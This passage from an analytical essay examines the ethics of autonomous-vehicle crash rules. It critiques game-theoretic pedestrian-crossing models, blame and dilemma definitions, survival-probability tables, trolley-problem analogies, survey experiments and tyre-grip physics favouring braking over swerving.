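Below the threshold, pedestrians always wait, an outcome Yoo and Slavkovik call "AV supremacy". At or above it, there are two equilibria, and Yoo and Slavkovik expect local norms and infrastructure to influence which one people follow.

### A car that would rather hit someone than stop

The threshold exists only because the occupant-protecting car ranks a collision above stopping. Yoo and Slavkovik explain that such a car gives more weight to the delay from yielding than to the risk of a "non-severe collision". This ranking may save the occupants time, but it doesn't protect them, because stopping for an ordinary pedestrian doesn't endanger them and hitting one might. Stopping for a carjacker could be dangerous, but a carjacker isn't just trying to cross, so the pedestrian's payoffs would have to change too.

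If the occupant-protecting car ranked stopping above a collision, it would stop for anyone who stepped out. Both types would then have the same preference order, and the two equilibria would exist for every value of p, with no threshold. Lin and Tian (2025) observe in their survey, *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, that dominant strategies are rare in realistic traffic. The occupant-protecting car has one here because its payoffs rank a collision above stopping, a ranking that few manufacturers would want to defend.

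Yoo and Slavkovik admit that always going may seem counterintuitive, but reply that their model covers dilemmas in which a collision is unavoidable, and that in normal traffic an occupant-protecting car would obey the rules and yield. But in their table, if the pedestrian goes and the car stops, she gets across safely and receives her best payoff, so the collision is avoidable.

The model works better if the car faces a different choice. Suppose the pedestrian steps out too late for any car to stop. Outsider-protecting cars swerve into a wall, and occupant-protecting cars brake in their lane and hit her. It now makes sense for an occupant-protecting car to rank hitting her above swerving. The threshold has the same form, but p is now the share of cars that swerve. If p is above the threshold, a purely selfish pedestrian would step out to save a few seconds, even though the swerve could kill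 a passenger.

This is the strongest version of the worry that a swerve rule would encourage reckless crossing, but the worry seems limited. If being hit is a million times as bad as getting across first is good, the threshold is about 0.999999, so a selfish pedestrian would step out only if she were almost certain that the car would swerve and that the swerve would work. She would stay on the kerb even if 999 cars in 1,000 swerved. Millard-Ball's worry is more serious because it concerns ordinary crossings, where the car has room to stop and stepping out carries little risk.

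### What share of each type?

Yoo and Slavkovik advise policymakers to keep the share of outsider-protecting cars just below 1, to avoid pedestrian supremacy and keep some cars that deter people from stepping out.

The equilibria don't support this advice. At a share of 0.95, pedestrians either all wait or all step out, as they would at 1. If they wait, they would also have waited without the occupant-protecting cars. If they step out, those cars have deterred nobody, and they hit one pedestrian in twenty. The occupant-protecting cars prevent the outcome in which everyone steps out only when the share is below 0.9. Pedestrians then never cross first, which is the AV supremacy that Yoo and Slavkovik also want to avoid. No share produces a healthy balance in which pedestrians sometimes cross and sometimes give way.

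The advice looks even worse if the pedestrian moves first and the car can see her, as in Michieli and Badia's third model. An outsider-protecting car will stop once she is in the road, so she has no reason to believe it would keep going. Above the threshold, the equilibrium in which she waits disappears, leaving pedestrian supremacy with added collisions.

The formula implies that when collisions are worse, pedestrians will cross only if a larger share of cars protect outsiders. They will therefore wait at some shares where they would previously have stepped out. This contradicts another statement by Yoo and Slavkovik, that it takes more outsider-protecting cars to deter risky behaviour when collisions are worse.

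Yoo (2023), the doctoral thesis that introduced the model, calls the crossing equilibrium Pareto efficient and the waiting equilibrium inefficient. But above the threshold, neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, since the pedestrian does better in the crossing equilibrium and both types of car do better in the waiting one. At a share of exactly 0.9, the pedestrian's average payoff is 0 either way and the cars do better if she waits, so waiting is the Pareto improvement.

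Yoo and Slavkovik also hope that manufacturers will advertise the ethical principles their cars follow. If the cars carried visible labels, pedestrians could let the occupant-protecting ones pass and step out in front of the rest. That would prevent the collisions but also remove the uncertainty that the mixed fleet depends on. Outsider-protecting cars would then be as easy to exploit as Millard-Ball's cars.

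### Two cars that jointly determine who dies

Each of these games has only one car. Vicini, Albut and colleagues (2022) study the equilibria of an emergency in which two autonomous cars can stay in lane or swerve around an unpredictable obstacle. Naumov and Yew (2021) consider a similar situation in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, first circulated in 2019. They use formal logic to define what it means for one car, or several together, to face a dilemma, but don't try to predict or recommend an action.

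In their example, four pedestrians are stranded on a busy four-lane highway. Two self-driving cars, A and B, are heading towards them and can't stop. Each can pull left, drive straight on, or pull right into a bus. Bus C is to the right of car A, and bus D is to the right of car B. The table shows who dies.

| | B pulls left | B goes straight | B pulls right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A pulls left** | Pedestrians | People in A and B | People in B and bus D |
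| **A goes straight** | People in A and B | Pedestrians | People in B and bus D |
| **A pulls right** | People in A and bus C | People in A and bus C | People in both cars and both buses |

Naumov and Yew say that a car, or a group of cars, faces a dilemma between several outcomes if every action available to it guarantees a specific one of them, regardless of what everyone else does. It must also be impossible to drop any outcome from the list without breaking this condition.

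By this definition, car A's dilemma is between pulling right, which kills its own passengers and some people in bus C, and not pulling right, which guarantees only that one of three things will happen: the pedestrians die, the two cars collide, or car B hits bus D. A doesn't face a dilemma between killing the pedestrians and colliding with B, because it can't guarantee either. If it goes straight, B's action determines which one happens. If the cars communicate and decide together, they face a dilemma that neither faces alone, between four definite outcomes: the pedestrians' deaths, a head-on collision, A hitting bus C, or B hitting bus D.

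Naumov and Yew use a standard definition of blame, on which someone is to blame for an outcome if it happened and they had a strategy that would have prevented it. Since it is strange to blame a car, the agents could be the cars' designers. Suppose that A pulls left, B goes straight, and the head-on collision kills the passengers in both cars. A had no move that was sure to prevent this. Going straight fails if B pulls left, and pulling right fails if B also pulls right, because then everyone in both cars dies. The same is true of B. Neither is to blame on this definition, but the pair is, since they could have prevented those deaths by both going straight, although the pedestrians would have died instead. An investigator who examined each car's software separately would find nobody to blame for the collision.

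Another example has a single agent, who can go left and kill Alice or go right and kill Bob. A second version adds a neutral action that leaves it to chance which of them dies. The agent is to blame for the same things in both versions. If Alice dies, even through the neutral action, the agent could have saved her by going right. But only the first version is a dilemma, because in the second the agent can avoid choosing a victim. Naumov and Yew use these two versions to prove that their concept of a dilemma can't be defined in terms of blame.

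The result applies to lotteries such as the one based on Scharding's proposal. A car that draws lots avoids the dilemma in Naumov and Yew's sense, but whoever programmed it is still to blame, on the definition above, for the death of the person who loses. The same applies to a car that doesn't know which action kills which person, since Naumov and Yew hold that such an agent faces no dilemma. A manufacturer could therefore eliminate dilemmas by fitting worse sensors, which suggests that avoiding them shouldn't be a design goal in itself.

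Naumov and Yew also give each agent a limit on how much it will sacrifice. They measure the sacrifice in an action by how many more deaths it guarantees than the least deadly option, so four actions guaranteed to kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people involve sacrifices of 0, 4, 0 and 2. A passenger-first rule counts only deaths inside the car and sets the limit at 0. As an example, they cite Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes-Benz manager who said in 2016 that the car should save the people in it first. The company later retracted his statement.

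If only car A has this limit, it will never pull right, because that is certain to kill its passengers. This also changes B's situation, although B's software is unchanged. If B doesn't pull right, A can no longer hit bus C, so either the pedestrians die or there is a head-on collision.

If both cars have the limit, each will pull left or go straight. When they choose separately and at random, they collide head-on half the time, which kills the passengers the rule is meant to protect. They can avoid this by coordinating, but then the four pedestrians are certain to die. The limit rules out pulling right, so neither car is permitted to do anything that would guarantee the pedestrians' survival. If someone can be blamed only when they had an alternative, the blame for these deaths belongs to the people who set the limit and designed the coordination.

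## What a table of survival chances takes for granted

Anyone who reads an action off a payoff table like Danaher's accepts some or all of these assumptions:

- The listed actions are the only ones.
- The car knows each person's chance of survival.
- Outcomes don't depend on how people react.
- Survival is all that matters, so injuries don't count.
- One person's chances can be compared with another's, or added to them.
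- Nothing earlier counts, such as who was speeding or who was careless.

A rule that counts lives requires all six assumptions, but a passenger-first rule doesn't require comparisons between people, because it depends only on what happens to the passengers.

### Actions missing from the list

In 2018, an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *To Crash or Swerve?*, the car could have stopped in three seconds, but emergency braking didn't come into play until 1.3 seconds before impact. A table of survival chances drawn up at that point would have left out the best action, braking earlier.

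The table can also leave out actions that are possible during the emergency. Suppose the car on Danaher's street could scrape along the parked cars, which would slow it down and injure more people, but less severely. The numbers in the last row are invented.

| | Passenger | Each of four pedestrians | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brake, hit the pedestrians** | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| **Swerve, hit the wall** | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.97 |
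| **Scrape along the parked cars** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 4.10 |

With only the first two rows, maximin selects braking and counting lives selects the wall. Both select the parked cars once the third row is included, so the philosophical disagreement remains but no longer affects what the car does.

### Predicting who gets hurt

The car in the truck case would have to guess a great deal. Nyholm and Smids mention the truck's load and its speed at impact, how slippery the road is, whether the five passengers are wearing seat belts, and how robust the elderly pedestrian is.

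Some engineers have tried to predict injuries from the conditions of the impact. Pickering and Burnham tried this for pedestrians, using 108 British crashes from a project that began collecting data in 2000.

| Impact speed (km/h) | Slight injury | Severe injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 100% | – | – |
| 10–20 | 60% | 40% | – |
| 20–30 | 67% | 33% | – |
| 30–40 | 53% | 43% | 4% |
| 40–50 | 22% | 65% | 13% |
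| 50–60 | – | 89% | 11% |
| Over 60 | – | 50% | 50% |

The death rate appears to fall slightly from the 40–50 km/h band to the 50–60 km/h band, which is almost certainly noise. About 85% of the crashes happened below 50 km/h, leaving roughly 16 above it, so the 89% severe injury rate and 11% death rate in the 50–60 km/h band must represent eight severe injuries and one death. At the 95% confidence level, one death in nine crashes is consistent with a true death rate anywhere from under 1% to 48%. Measuring an 11% death rate to within three percentage points would take about 420 crashes in that band alone.

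To estimate the risk to the car's occupants, Pickering and Burnham predict how far the front of the car will crumple against a barrier. They treat the car as a single spring, whose stiffness they fitted to a detailed computer simulation of a 2010 Toyota Yaris crashing at 35 mph. The spring model predicts 0.584 metres of crumpling and the detailed simulation 0.5625, a difference of 3.9%. The detailed simulation came very close to a physical crash test. However, the 3.9% is for the same simulated crash they used to fit the spring. It is also only an error in crumpling distance, and they don't compare the model's predictions with injuries to real occupants.

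Small errors in crumpling can become large errors in cost, because Pickering and Burnham's five levels of severity cost 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400 per person. With two occupants and an initial speed of 20 metres per second, the predicted crumpling is 0.687 metres. That is 70.5% of the way from the level costing 36 to the level costing 576, so the cost per occupant should be:

0.705 × 576 + 0.295 × 36 ≈ 417

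For two occupants, that makes 834. The published figure of 390.2, given earlier in the comparison of moral rules, comes from swapping the two percentages. Correcting it reverses the choice. The figure for hitting two pedestrians is 476.4, so the utilitarian car should steer into them rather than the barrier. The totals of 2,150 and 1,531 for the fifteen cases contain the same mistake, although the utilitarian total would still be lower.

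Error in the spring model can also reverse a choice. Hitting three pedestrians has a cost of 714.7, so with a corrected barrier cost of 834, the car steers into all three. If the model overestimates crumpling by 3.9% here as well, the true crumpling is about 0.661 metres and the barrier cost is only about 656, so the car should have hit the barrier.

An error in the survival chances can also reverse the choice. Suppose the software estimates that each pedestrian on Danaher's street has a 0.76 chance of surviving being hit. Braking then yields 0.99 + 4 × 0.76 = 4.03 expected survivors, against 3.97 for the wall, so a car that maximizes expected survivors brakes. If the true chance is 0.72, braking yields only 3.87, and by the same rule the car should have swerved. The two options break even at 0.745, so an error of four percentage points is enough to reverse the choice here.

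Under a rule that counts lives, such a mistake only slightly reduces the expected number of survivors. Here the loss is 0.10, and it could never exceed the sum of the four errors, which is 0.16. The mistake can still matter greatly to one person, since the passenger's own chance of survival is 0.99 or 0.01 depending on the estimate. Maximin doesn't limit the total loss in this way. In the earlier example, moving the passenger's chance from 0.04 to 0.06 changed the expected number of survivors by 2.83.

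Better data would narrow these margins. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Human injury-based safety decision of automated vehicles*, built a real-time injury model from accumulated crash data and used it to choose between manoeuvres. *Autonomous vehicle safety* uses California's reports of autonomous-vehicle crashes from 2014 to May 2024 to predict whether a crash injures anyone. But crash reports cover only what the vehicles did, and a payoff table also needs the result of the manoeuvre the car didn't perform. Nyholm and Smids point out that even an accurate average for pedestrians may be a poor guide to one elderly man's chances.

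### People who react

The truck driver in Nyholm and Smids's case might steer back into her lane, or brake half a second before the crash. Suppose anyone in a collision has a 0.05 chance of survival and everyone else has a 0.99 chance. If the car stays in its lane and the truck keeps coming, there are 5 × 0.05 + 0.99 = 1.24 expected survivors. If the car swerves onto the pavement, there are 5 × 0.99 + 0.05 = 5.00. But if the car stays in its lane and the truck driver steers back in time, there is no collision, and the expected number is 6 × 0.99 = 5.94. A car programmed to maximize expected survivors should therefore stay in its lane if it estimates a more than 80% chance that the driver will steer back.

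The pedestrian can react as well. If he has an even chance of jumping clear of a swerving car, his chance of survival rises from 0.05 to 0.52. The car should then stay in its lane only if the truck driver is more than 90% likely to steer back. Nobody has good statistics on how people behave in these moments. Nyholm and Smids suggest that designers may have to rely on simulation experiments instead.

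A table can include people's reactions if someone predicts them separately for each action. It is harder to account for people who adjust to the rule itself, like the pedestrians in the crossing games, because their behaviour changes which situations the car will face, and each situation has its own table.

### Injuries, and adding people up

Nobody died in the British crashes at 20–30 km/h, but a third of the victims had severe injuries. Suppose a car can either hit five pedestrians at 25 km/h or swerve into a wall, where its passenger has a 0.99 chance of surviving, and will be unhurt if they do. With these data, the table shows a survival chance of 1.00 for everyone if the car hits the pedestrians. Counting lives and maximin therefore both select hitting them, which avoids a 1% risk of one death but causes 1.65 severe injuries on average. Anyone who thinks a severe injury is more than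 1/165 as bad as a death should prefer the wall.

In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Evans, de Moura and colleagues replace survival with the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to grade injuries from minor to unsurvivable. They estimate harm from the difference in velocity between the two road users, which researchers have used for decades to measure collision severity.

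Including injuries makes comparisons between people harder. Pickering and Burnham have to put car damage and pedestrian impacts on one scale, so they match the point where the car's crumple zone is used up to hitting a pedestrian at about 56 km/h. In their pedestrian data, everyone hit at around that speed was severely injured or killed, but they describe crumpling up to that point as low risk for the occupants. A different match would change whom the car hits, and crash data alone can't determine which match is right, because that depends on how bad each injury is.

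Adding up chances raises a separate problem. Suppose braking lowers one pedestrian's chance of survival from 0.99 to 0.05, while swerving towards a crowded pavement lowers the chances of 100 people by 0.01 each. The total loss is 0.94 if the car brakes and 1.00 if it swerves, so a car that adds up the losses will brake. It almost certainly kills one person to spare 100 others a 1% risk each. A critic could say that nobody on the pavement has a complaint nearly as strong as the pedestrian's. A defender of adding would answer that swerving kills one person on the pavement on average, and that this death is just as bad even though nobody can know in advance who will die.

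The sum also leaves out whether people live or die together. In Krügel and Uhl's example, one option has a 1/2 chance of killing one person, and the other has a 1/3 chance of killing two. Expected deaths are 0.50 and 0.67, so maximising expected survivors favours the first option. Someone who most wants to avoid any death would choose the second. Krügel and Uhl argue that utilitarianism doesn't settle the choice, because it is compatible with several ways of evaluating uncertain events.

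### What happened before the emergency

A speeding car and a careful one can face the same table of survival chances. The table can also be the same for Kauppinen's drunken racers and his misdirected marathon runners, although he thinks the car should treat the two groups differently.

Some critics think it is a moral mistake to look only at the emergency. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recalls a lecture by the novelist Dorothy Allison about a puzzle in which a single lifeboat can reach either five people or one. Allison refused to choose and said the only proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats. The philosopher Allen Wood found her answer more sensible than most of what philosophers say about such cases.

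Allison's answer doesn't help someone who is already holding the tiller. It suits car designers better, since they decide how fast the car approaches a row of parked cars as well as what it does when someone steps out. The decision about speed probably saves more lives than the crash rule, and a designer who works only on the crash rule ignores it.

### How crash planning differs from the trolley problem

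Nyholm and Smids argued in 2016 that three differences make the trolley problem a poor guide to crash rules.

They begin with how the decision is made. In the usual trolley case, one person has to choose on the spot and may consider only a few facts, such as how many people are on each track. Groups that might include engineers, lawyers, manufacturers and ordinary citizens set crash rules in advance, and they can and should consider anything they think is morally relevant.

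Another difference is that the trolley problem leaves out responsibility, which nobody can ignore after a real crash. Nyholm describes how, when philosophy teachers present the problem, a student often asks whether pushing someone off a bridge would mean going to jail, and the teacher usually says to set that aside. Nyholm and Smids say society has to work out who must make cars safe beforehand and who must answer for deaths and injuries afterwards.

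Finally, trolley cases stipulate outcomes that would be uncertain in a real crash. Many people would refuse to swerve into a pedestrian if he was certain to die, even to save five passengers. Nyholm and Smids ask what these people would say if his risk of death were 10%, or 1%. They think reasoning about risks is different in kind from choosing between known outcomes, and they conclude that the trolley literature may not be a particularly good source of guidance.

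### Keeling's defence of idealised cases

Keeling compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. The law describes particles that take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, but the law predicts fairly well how many real gases behave. In the same way, Keeling thinks a simplified case can isolate one morally relevant feature and show what difference it makes. He quotes Frances Kamm, who says philosophers construct these cases like scientific experiments, so that rival principles give different answers.

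In one of Keeling's own cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An autonomous car can brake, in which case the motorcycle will kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving them. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling finds that too demanding and concludes that it matters whether the car does harm or merely allows it. The case is useful despite being unrealistic, although a utilitarian could reject the intuition that accelerating is too much to require.

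His strongest reply is about uncertainty. Trolley cases can help set the utilities a car needs to calculate expected utility. Suppose killing the pedestrian in the truck case is w times as bad as the death of one passenger, and swerving is sure to save all five. If the pedestrian is certain to die, swerving is wrong when w is above 5. If his risk is 10%, it is wrong only when w is above 50, and at 1% only when w is above 500. Somebody who rejects the certain killing but accepts the 1% risk is using the same reasoning in both cases, with a value of w between 5 and 500. The trolley case supplies the lower limit.

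This doesn't work for an absolute ban on killing bystanders. If no number of lives could justify killing the pedestrian, w is infinite, and even a one-in-a-million risk of killing them rules out swerving, along with most ordinary driving. Someone who believes in such a ban has to say how much risk is acceptable, and they can't work that out from cases where the outcomes are known for sure. Krügel and Uhl's example of one death against two is also a problem for Keeling's reply, since people can agree on how bad each outcome is and still rank the risks differently. Still, Nyholm and Smids are wrong that risk makes trolley cases irrelevant.

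On **responsibility**, Keeling replies that the moral factors in the trolley case remain relevant even if a real crash involves additional ones. That is true, but the weight of one factor can depend on another. Kauppinen thinks three lives outweigh one when the three are misdirected runners, but not when they are reckless racers. If he is right, a designer can't use cases where everyone is innocent to work out how much the number of lives matters, and then correct separately for fault. Nyholm and Smids's objection is therefore partly right. Results from trolley cases may not carry over to crashes where somebody is to blame, though this doesn't show that trolley cases are useless.

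Keeling has no direct answer to the point about planning in advance, and it holds up better than the others. A designer can look at thousands of possible crashes together, allow for errors in the estimates, and change the rule after seeing how it performs. For instance, she could have the car leave its lane only if swerving beats braking by a clear margin. A bystander at a switch can't do any of this. But philosophers can invent cases about planning too. In 1996, Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance that someone had to program in advance, either always to rush dying patients to hospital, even if that meant hitting pedestrians, or never to do so.

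Keeling also concedes that there is a "decisive objection" to algorithms like Leben's, and Nyholm, who takes the opposing view, has moved closer to Keeling's. In 2023 Nyholm still argued that crashes differ from trolley cases, but he thought comparing them was useful as one method among several, if only because listing the differences helps to show what matters in real crashes.

### What people choose under risk

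*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments, with 1,638 people in total, that replaced the certainty of death with risk. In the scenario, a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of an autonomous car. The car can make an emergency stop in its lane and risk hitting the pedestrian, or swerve while braking and risk hitting a bystander on the pavement.

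In the first experiment, with 872 people, the risk of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%. Some participants learned that the risk of hitting the bystander was 50%, and more than 85% of them preferred the car to stay in its lane. Others learned that the car couldn't estimate the bystander's risk, and about 70% of them preferred it to stay.

Participants weren't simply minimising the risk of a collision. Swerving was clearly safer when the pedestrian's risk was 80% and the bystander's 50%. Yet if the three risk levels had equal numbers of participants and the 85% covers all of them, fewer than 45% can have chosen to swerve in that case. Nobody swerved when the pedestrian's risk was 20%. Part of the preference may come from wanting to protect someone on the pavement rather than from attachment to staying in lane.

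The unknown risk is hard to enter in a table. A designer might enter 50%, having no reason to think a collision more likely than a safe escape. That would make the two versions of the scenario identical, yet at least twice as many people swerved when the risk was unknown. Perhaps they assumed it was below 50%. A car that always brakes in its lane avoids the problem because it needs no information about the alternatives, which the Society for Risk Analysis presents as an advantage of the rule.

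In the second experiment, 766 people gave their judgments after the event. If the car had stayed in its lane, participants' views did not depend on whether it had hit anyone. If it had swerved, about 40% preferred swerving when nobody was hit, but fewer than 20% did when there was a collision, even though the risks at the moment of choice were the same. A manufacturer whose car swerves for good reasons can therefore expect much harsher judgment after a collision than one whose car stays in its lane.

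Krügel and Uhl go further and study a situation with no emergency. In their German survey, people chose where to position a car between two other vehicles. Krügel and Uhl called this *a continuous trolley problem in regular road traffic*, because each position distributes the risk differently.

The middle isn't always the best position. Suppose there are five people in the car on the left, one in the car on the right, and one in the autonomous car between them. Any collision kills everyone in both vehicles, so a collision on the left kills six people and one on the right kills two. Suppose also that each step away from a vehicle divides the chance of hitting it by a fixed number, and each step towards it multiplies the chance by the same number. The position with the fewest expected deaths is then to the right of the middle. It has about 13% fewer expected deaths than the middle, but the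 chance of a collision, and so of the autonomous car's passenger dying, is about 15% higher.

Participants did move the car in that direction, as passengers too. To check that they understood this raised their own risk, Krügel and Uhl invited some of them back and asked where their risk of a collision was lowest. The 51 who could move the car put it almost exactly in the middle, and 50 of another 57 picked the right answer from two pictures. Participants seem to have understood the question, though they might not accept a small extra risk for others in a real car.

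Participants also gave a lone cyclist slightly more room than a lone driver, although the evidence for this was weak when there was one person on each side. Cyclists' greater vulnerability can't explain the difference, because every collision in the study was fatal to everyone involved. Krügel and Uhl suggest it might be justified because cyclists impose less risk on other people, which a table of survival chances doesn't include.

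## Braking against swerving: tyre grip, impact speed and road evidence

Danaher's table treats braking and swerving as manoeuvres a car can perform equally well. Rebecca Davnall, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, thinks the physics of tyres rules this out. She argues that a car in the single-vehicle dilemma should always brake as hard as it can in a straight line, whoever is in front of it. Few philosophers had mentioned this answer, but she quotes Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google's X project, who said in 2016 that the answer is "almost always 'slam on the brakes'".

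### One grip budget

Only the tyres can slow a car or turn it. The part of a rolling tyre that touches the road is momentarily still, so static friction holds it in place. If braking or turning requires more force than static friction can provide, the tyre starts to slide and the weaker kinetic friction takes over, which is why drivers learn not to brake so hard that the wheels lock.

Davnall compares tyre grip to a budget that braking and steering share. A car that is already braking as hard as it can has no grip left for turning. To swerve, it must either brake less, and so hit something at a higher speed, or exceed the available grip and skid.

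A pedestrian's risk of death rises steeply with impact speed. Davnall cites research by Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander, who found that the risk at 50 km/h is more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h.

Skidding creates a different danger, because the car may spin and hit something side-on. Car makers design bonnets to lift a pedestrian out of the way and crumple zones to protect the occupants, but both work best when the car hits squarely with its front. Davnall quotes D. C. Richards's estimates of a driver's risk of death:

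| Change in speed during the impact | Frontal crash | Impact on the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 3% | 25% |
| 40 mph | 17% | 85% |

In Danaher's scenario, these figures apply to the crash into the wall, since a car that hits pedestrians barely changes speed and its passenger is in little danger. He gives the passenger a 0.01 chance of surviving the wall, which is extreme given that a driver who hit it head-on at 30 mph would have a chance of about 0.97.

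Some dilemmas in the literature rule out braking by assuming that the brakes have failed. Davnall replies that brake failure is rare in modern cars and seldom happens without warning, and that a driverless car should monitor its own brakes and require servicing. Bends are another possible exception, because a car on a bend has to steer to stay in its lane. She thinks this is less of a problem than it looks, since cars take sharp bends slowly and so have grip to spare.

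### A worked example

Suppose the coefficient of friction is 0.8, a typical value for a dry road. The tyres can then slow or turn the car at up to 0.8 × 9.81 = 7.85 metres per second squared. With no reaction delay, a car travelling at speed v needs these lengths of road:

stopping distance = v² / (2 × 7.85)

distance needed to move w metres sideways = v × √(2w / 7.85)

The second formula assumes that the car uses all its grip for steering. Braking from 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the car stops in 12.3 m, so it hits a person 10 m ahead at about 22 km/h. If it steers instead, it moves 2 m sideways in 9.9 m of road and just misses them. But it is still travelling at about 50 km/h and pointing more than 20 degrees away from its original direction. Straightening up takes roughly another 10 m and carries it a further 2 m sideways. The car ends up about 4 m from its original line, which on many streets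 is in the next lane or on the pavement.

The car can do better by braking and steering together. Because the two forces act at right angles, the sum of their squares must stay within the square of the tyres' grip limit. A car that uses 65% of its grip for steering therefore still has 76% for braking. From 50 km/h, that car still moves 2 m sideways within 10 m, because braking gives it more time, and it passes the person at about 35 km/h. Davnall is right that a swerving car is faster than one that only brakes, but the difference here is 13 km/h, about half the difference for a car that only steers.

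### Does the physics justify "always"?

The comparison depends heavily on speed. Doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance but only doubles the distance needed to swerve.

| Speed | Stopping distance | To move 2 m sideways | To move 2 m sideways and straighten up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.4 m | 5.9 m | 8.4 m |
| 50 km/h | 12.3 m | 9.9 m | 14.0 m |
| 70 km/h | 24.1 m | 13.9 m | 19.6 m |
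| 100 km/h | 49.2 m | 19.8 m | 28.0 m |

At 30 km/h, a car that is too close to a person to stop is also too close to move 2 m aside. At 50 km/h, steering can help only if the person is roughly 10 to 12 m ahead, and braking in that range reduces the impact speed to less than 25 km/h. These results support Davnall's argument for most city driving.

At 100 km/h, swerving can avoid a collision that braking can't. Suppose a person is 40 m ahead and the next lane is empty. A car that brakes in a straight line hits them at about 43 km/h. It can miss them by moving 2 m sideways and straightening up within those 40 m, which takes only about half the available grip. In the British crash data discussed earlier, 13% of pedestrians in the 40–50 km/h band died and 65% had severe injuries, so the swerve would have to be very dangerous to be worse than braking.

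Davnall defines the dilemma so that both actions cause a collision, which excludes this example. But she also argues against swerving around a person when nothing else is nearby. She imagines an empty car on a straight road with flat verges when the only person at the roadside steps out. Certainty of missing them would require knowing that the car could turn sharply enough, that the grip was consistent, and that the verge had no hidden bumps or ditches. Certainty seems too strict a test, because the choice should depend on how the risks of swerving and braking compare, and braking at motorway speed can still end in a very dangerous impact.

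Her warning is sound in the most extreme emergencies. She says that if a car would still hit the obstacle at more than 50 mph (80 km/h) after braking as hard as possible, any swerve sharp enough to avoid it would be absurdly risky. A car travelling at 100 km/h would hit a person that fast only if the person were less than about 18 m ahead when it began braking, and the car needs nearly 20 m to move 2 m sideways. If the person is 40 m ahead, she would be wrong to call the swerve "wildly uncontrolled".

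If the coefficient of friction falls to 0.4 on a slippery road, the stopping distance from 50 km/h doubles to 24.6 m, while the distance needed to move 2 m sideways rises only from 9.9 m to 14.0 m. In theory, this makes steering more useful relative to braking. However, the car also skids more easily, and Davnall doubts that sensors can measure small variations in grip.

Even on Danaher's street, tyre physics doesn't determine whether the car should brake or swerve. Suppose the four pedestrians are 10 m ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. If it only brakes, it hits them at 22 km/h, and the estimate from the British data is about 1.3 severe injuries and no deaths. If it brakes and steers together, it might hit the wall at about 35 km/h (22 mph). Richards puts the risk of death in a frontal crash at 3% at 30 mph, and the risk at 22 mph is presumably lower. Someone trying to minimise harm could reasonably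 choose the wall if the car stays under control and its occupants aren't badly injured. Davnall therefore has to show that the car couldn't have enough information to make this choice safely.

### What sensors can and cannot tell the car

Davnall's easiest target is a rule that judges people by who they are. One version of the dilemma involves drunken pedestrians, but illness or disability can also cause staggering and slurred speech. In a very large survey that she cites, people preferred a car to hit a criminal rather than an ordinary adult, and slightly preferred it to hit an ordinary adult rather than an executive. Cameras cannot detect a criminal record, and a crash is over before a car could search a database, so cars would have to constantly collect personal data about everyone nearby to use such facts. Davnall objects to the loss of privacy and expects richer pedestrians to find ways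 of feeding the system false data.

A rule that only counts people avoids most of this, but she thinks it has problems of its own. A car's sensors view a crowd from the side, so they may miss a third or fourth person standing behind the two they have detected. Clothing can hide how frail someone is, and a car that hits several athletic young adults might do less harm than one that swerves into a single elderly person. People also move, so if schoolchildren run into the road and the car swerves towards the pavement, the children may jump back into its path.

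Most of these problems apply to both actions. Someone may be hidden behind the group in the road as easily as behind the group on the pavement, so an uncertain headcount is not in itself a reason to prefer braking. Davnall's case is stronger where swerving adds uncertainty. On a busy pavement, a pedestrian can step out of a shop or from behind a parked van. A car that suddenly leaves its lane is also harder for people to predict than one that brakes in a straight line, and it may startle other drivers into dangerous manoeuvres.

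One of her objections has weakened since 2019. She thought collecting and updating data on kerbs and road surfaces for whole road networks was still a distant prospect. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Such maps can show walls but not people who have just stepped out in front of them.

Davnall's rule also has legal advantages. As Davnall notes, under the British Highway Code drivers should brake immediately in an emergency and avoid locking the wheels, so a manufacturer could say that its cars do what human drivers are legally expected to do.

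### When other vehicles are moving too

Davnall doesn't extend "always" to crashes with several moving vehicles. In the truck case, even a stopped car would be hit violently. If the truck is far enough away and the kerb is low, she accepts that it may be safer to mount the kerb and then make an emergency stop. On a narrow or crowded street, the car may have no clear space to move into.

She still thinks braking is a good start. It makes the truck travel further before impact, which gives its driver more time to correct, and a slower car can turn more sharply. Braking directly increases only one risk, that a vehicle behind will run into the car. Davnall considers this risk serious but usually less dangerous, because both vehicles start at about the same speed and the rear of a car protects its occupants fairly well.

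Davnall's hardest example is a tarpaulin that blows into the road while a large truck is following too closely. Braking gently and driving over the tarpaulin would give the best outcome. But a car that may do this needs a general rule about which objects it is allowed to hit, and a mistake could mean driving into a person. She leans towards caution about whatever is ahead, but admits that an emergency stop could sometimes cause more harm.

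A Waymo robotaxi has made the kind of manoeuvre that the truck case requires. CarExpert's *Watch this robot taxi avoid an accident like a human* describes video of a vehicle heading straight for the robotaxi, which swerved off the road, kept control on the unpaved surface and flashed its lights. A car that could only brake in its lane might not have escaped. But the adjacent space was clear, so the robotaxi didn't have to endanger anybody else.

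An evasive manoeuvre can also cause harm. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a human test driver who reacted quickly to avoid what he thought would be a collision. His reaction contributed to a different collision, which injured somebody.

### What Waymo's crash figures show

Over 271.3 million miles through June 2026, Waymo recorded 82% fewer injury crashes than it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The table shows some of the crash types included in that figure.

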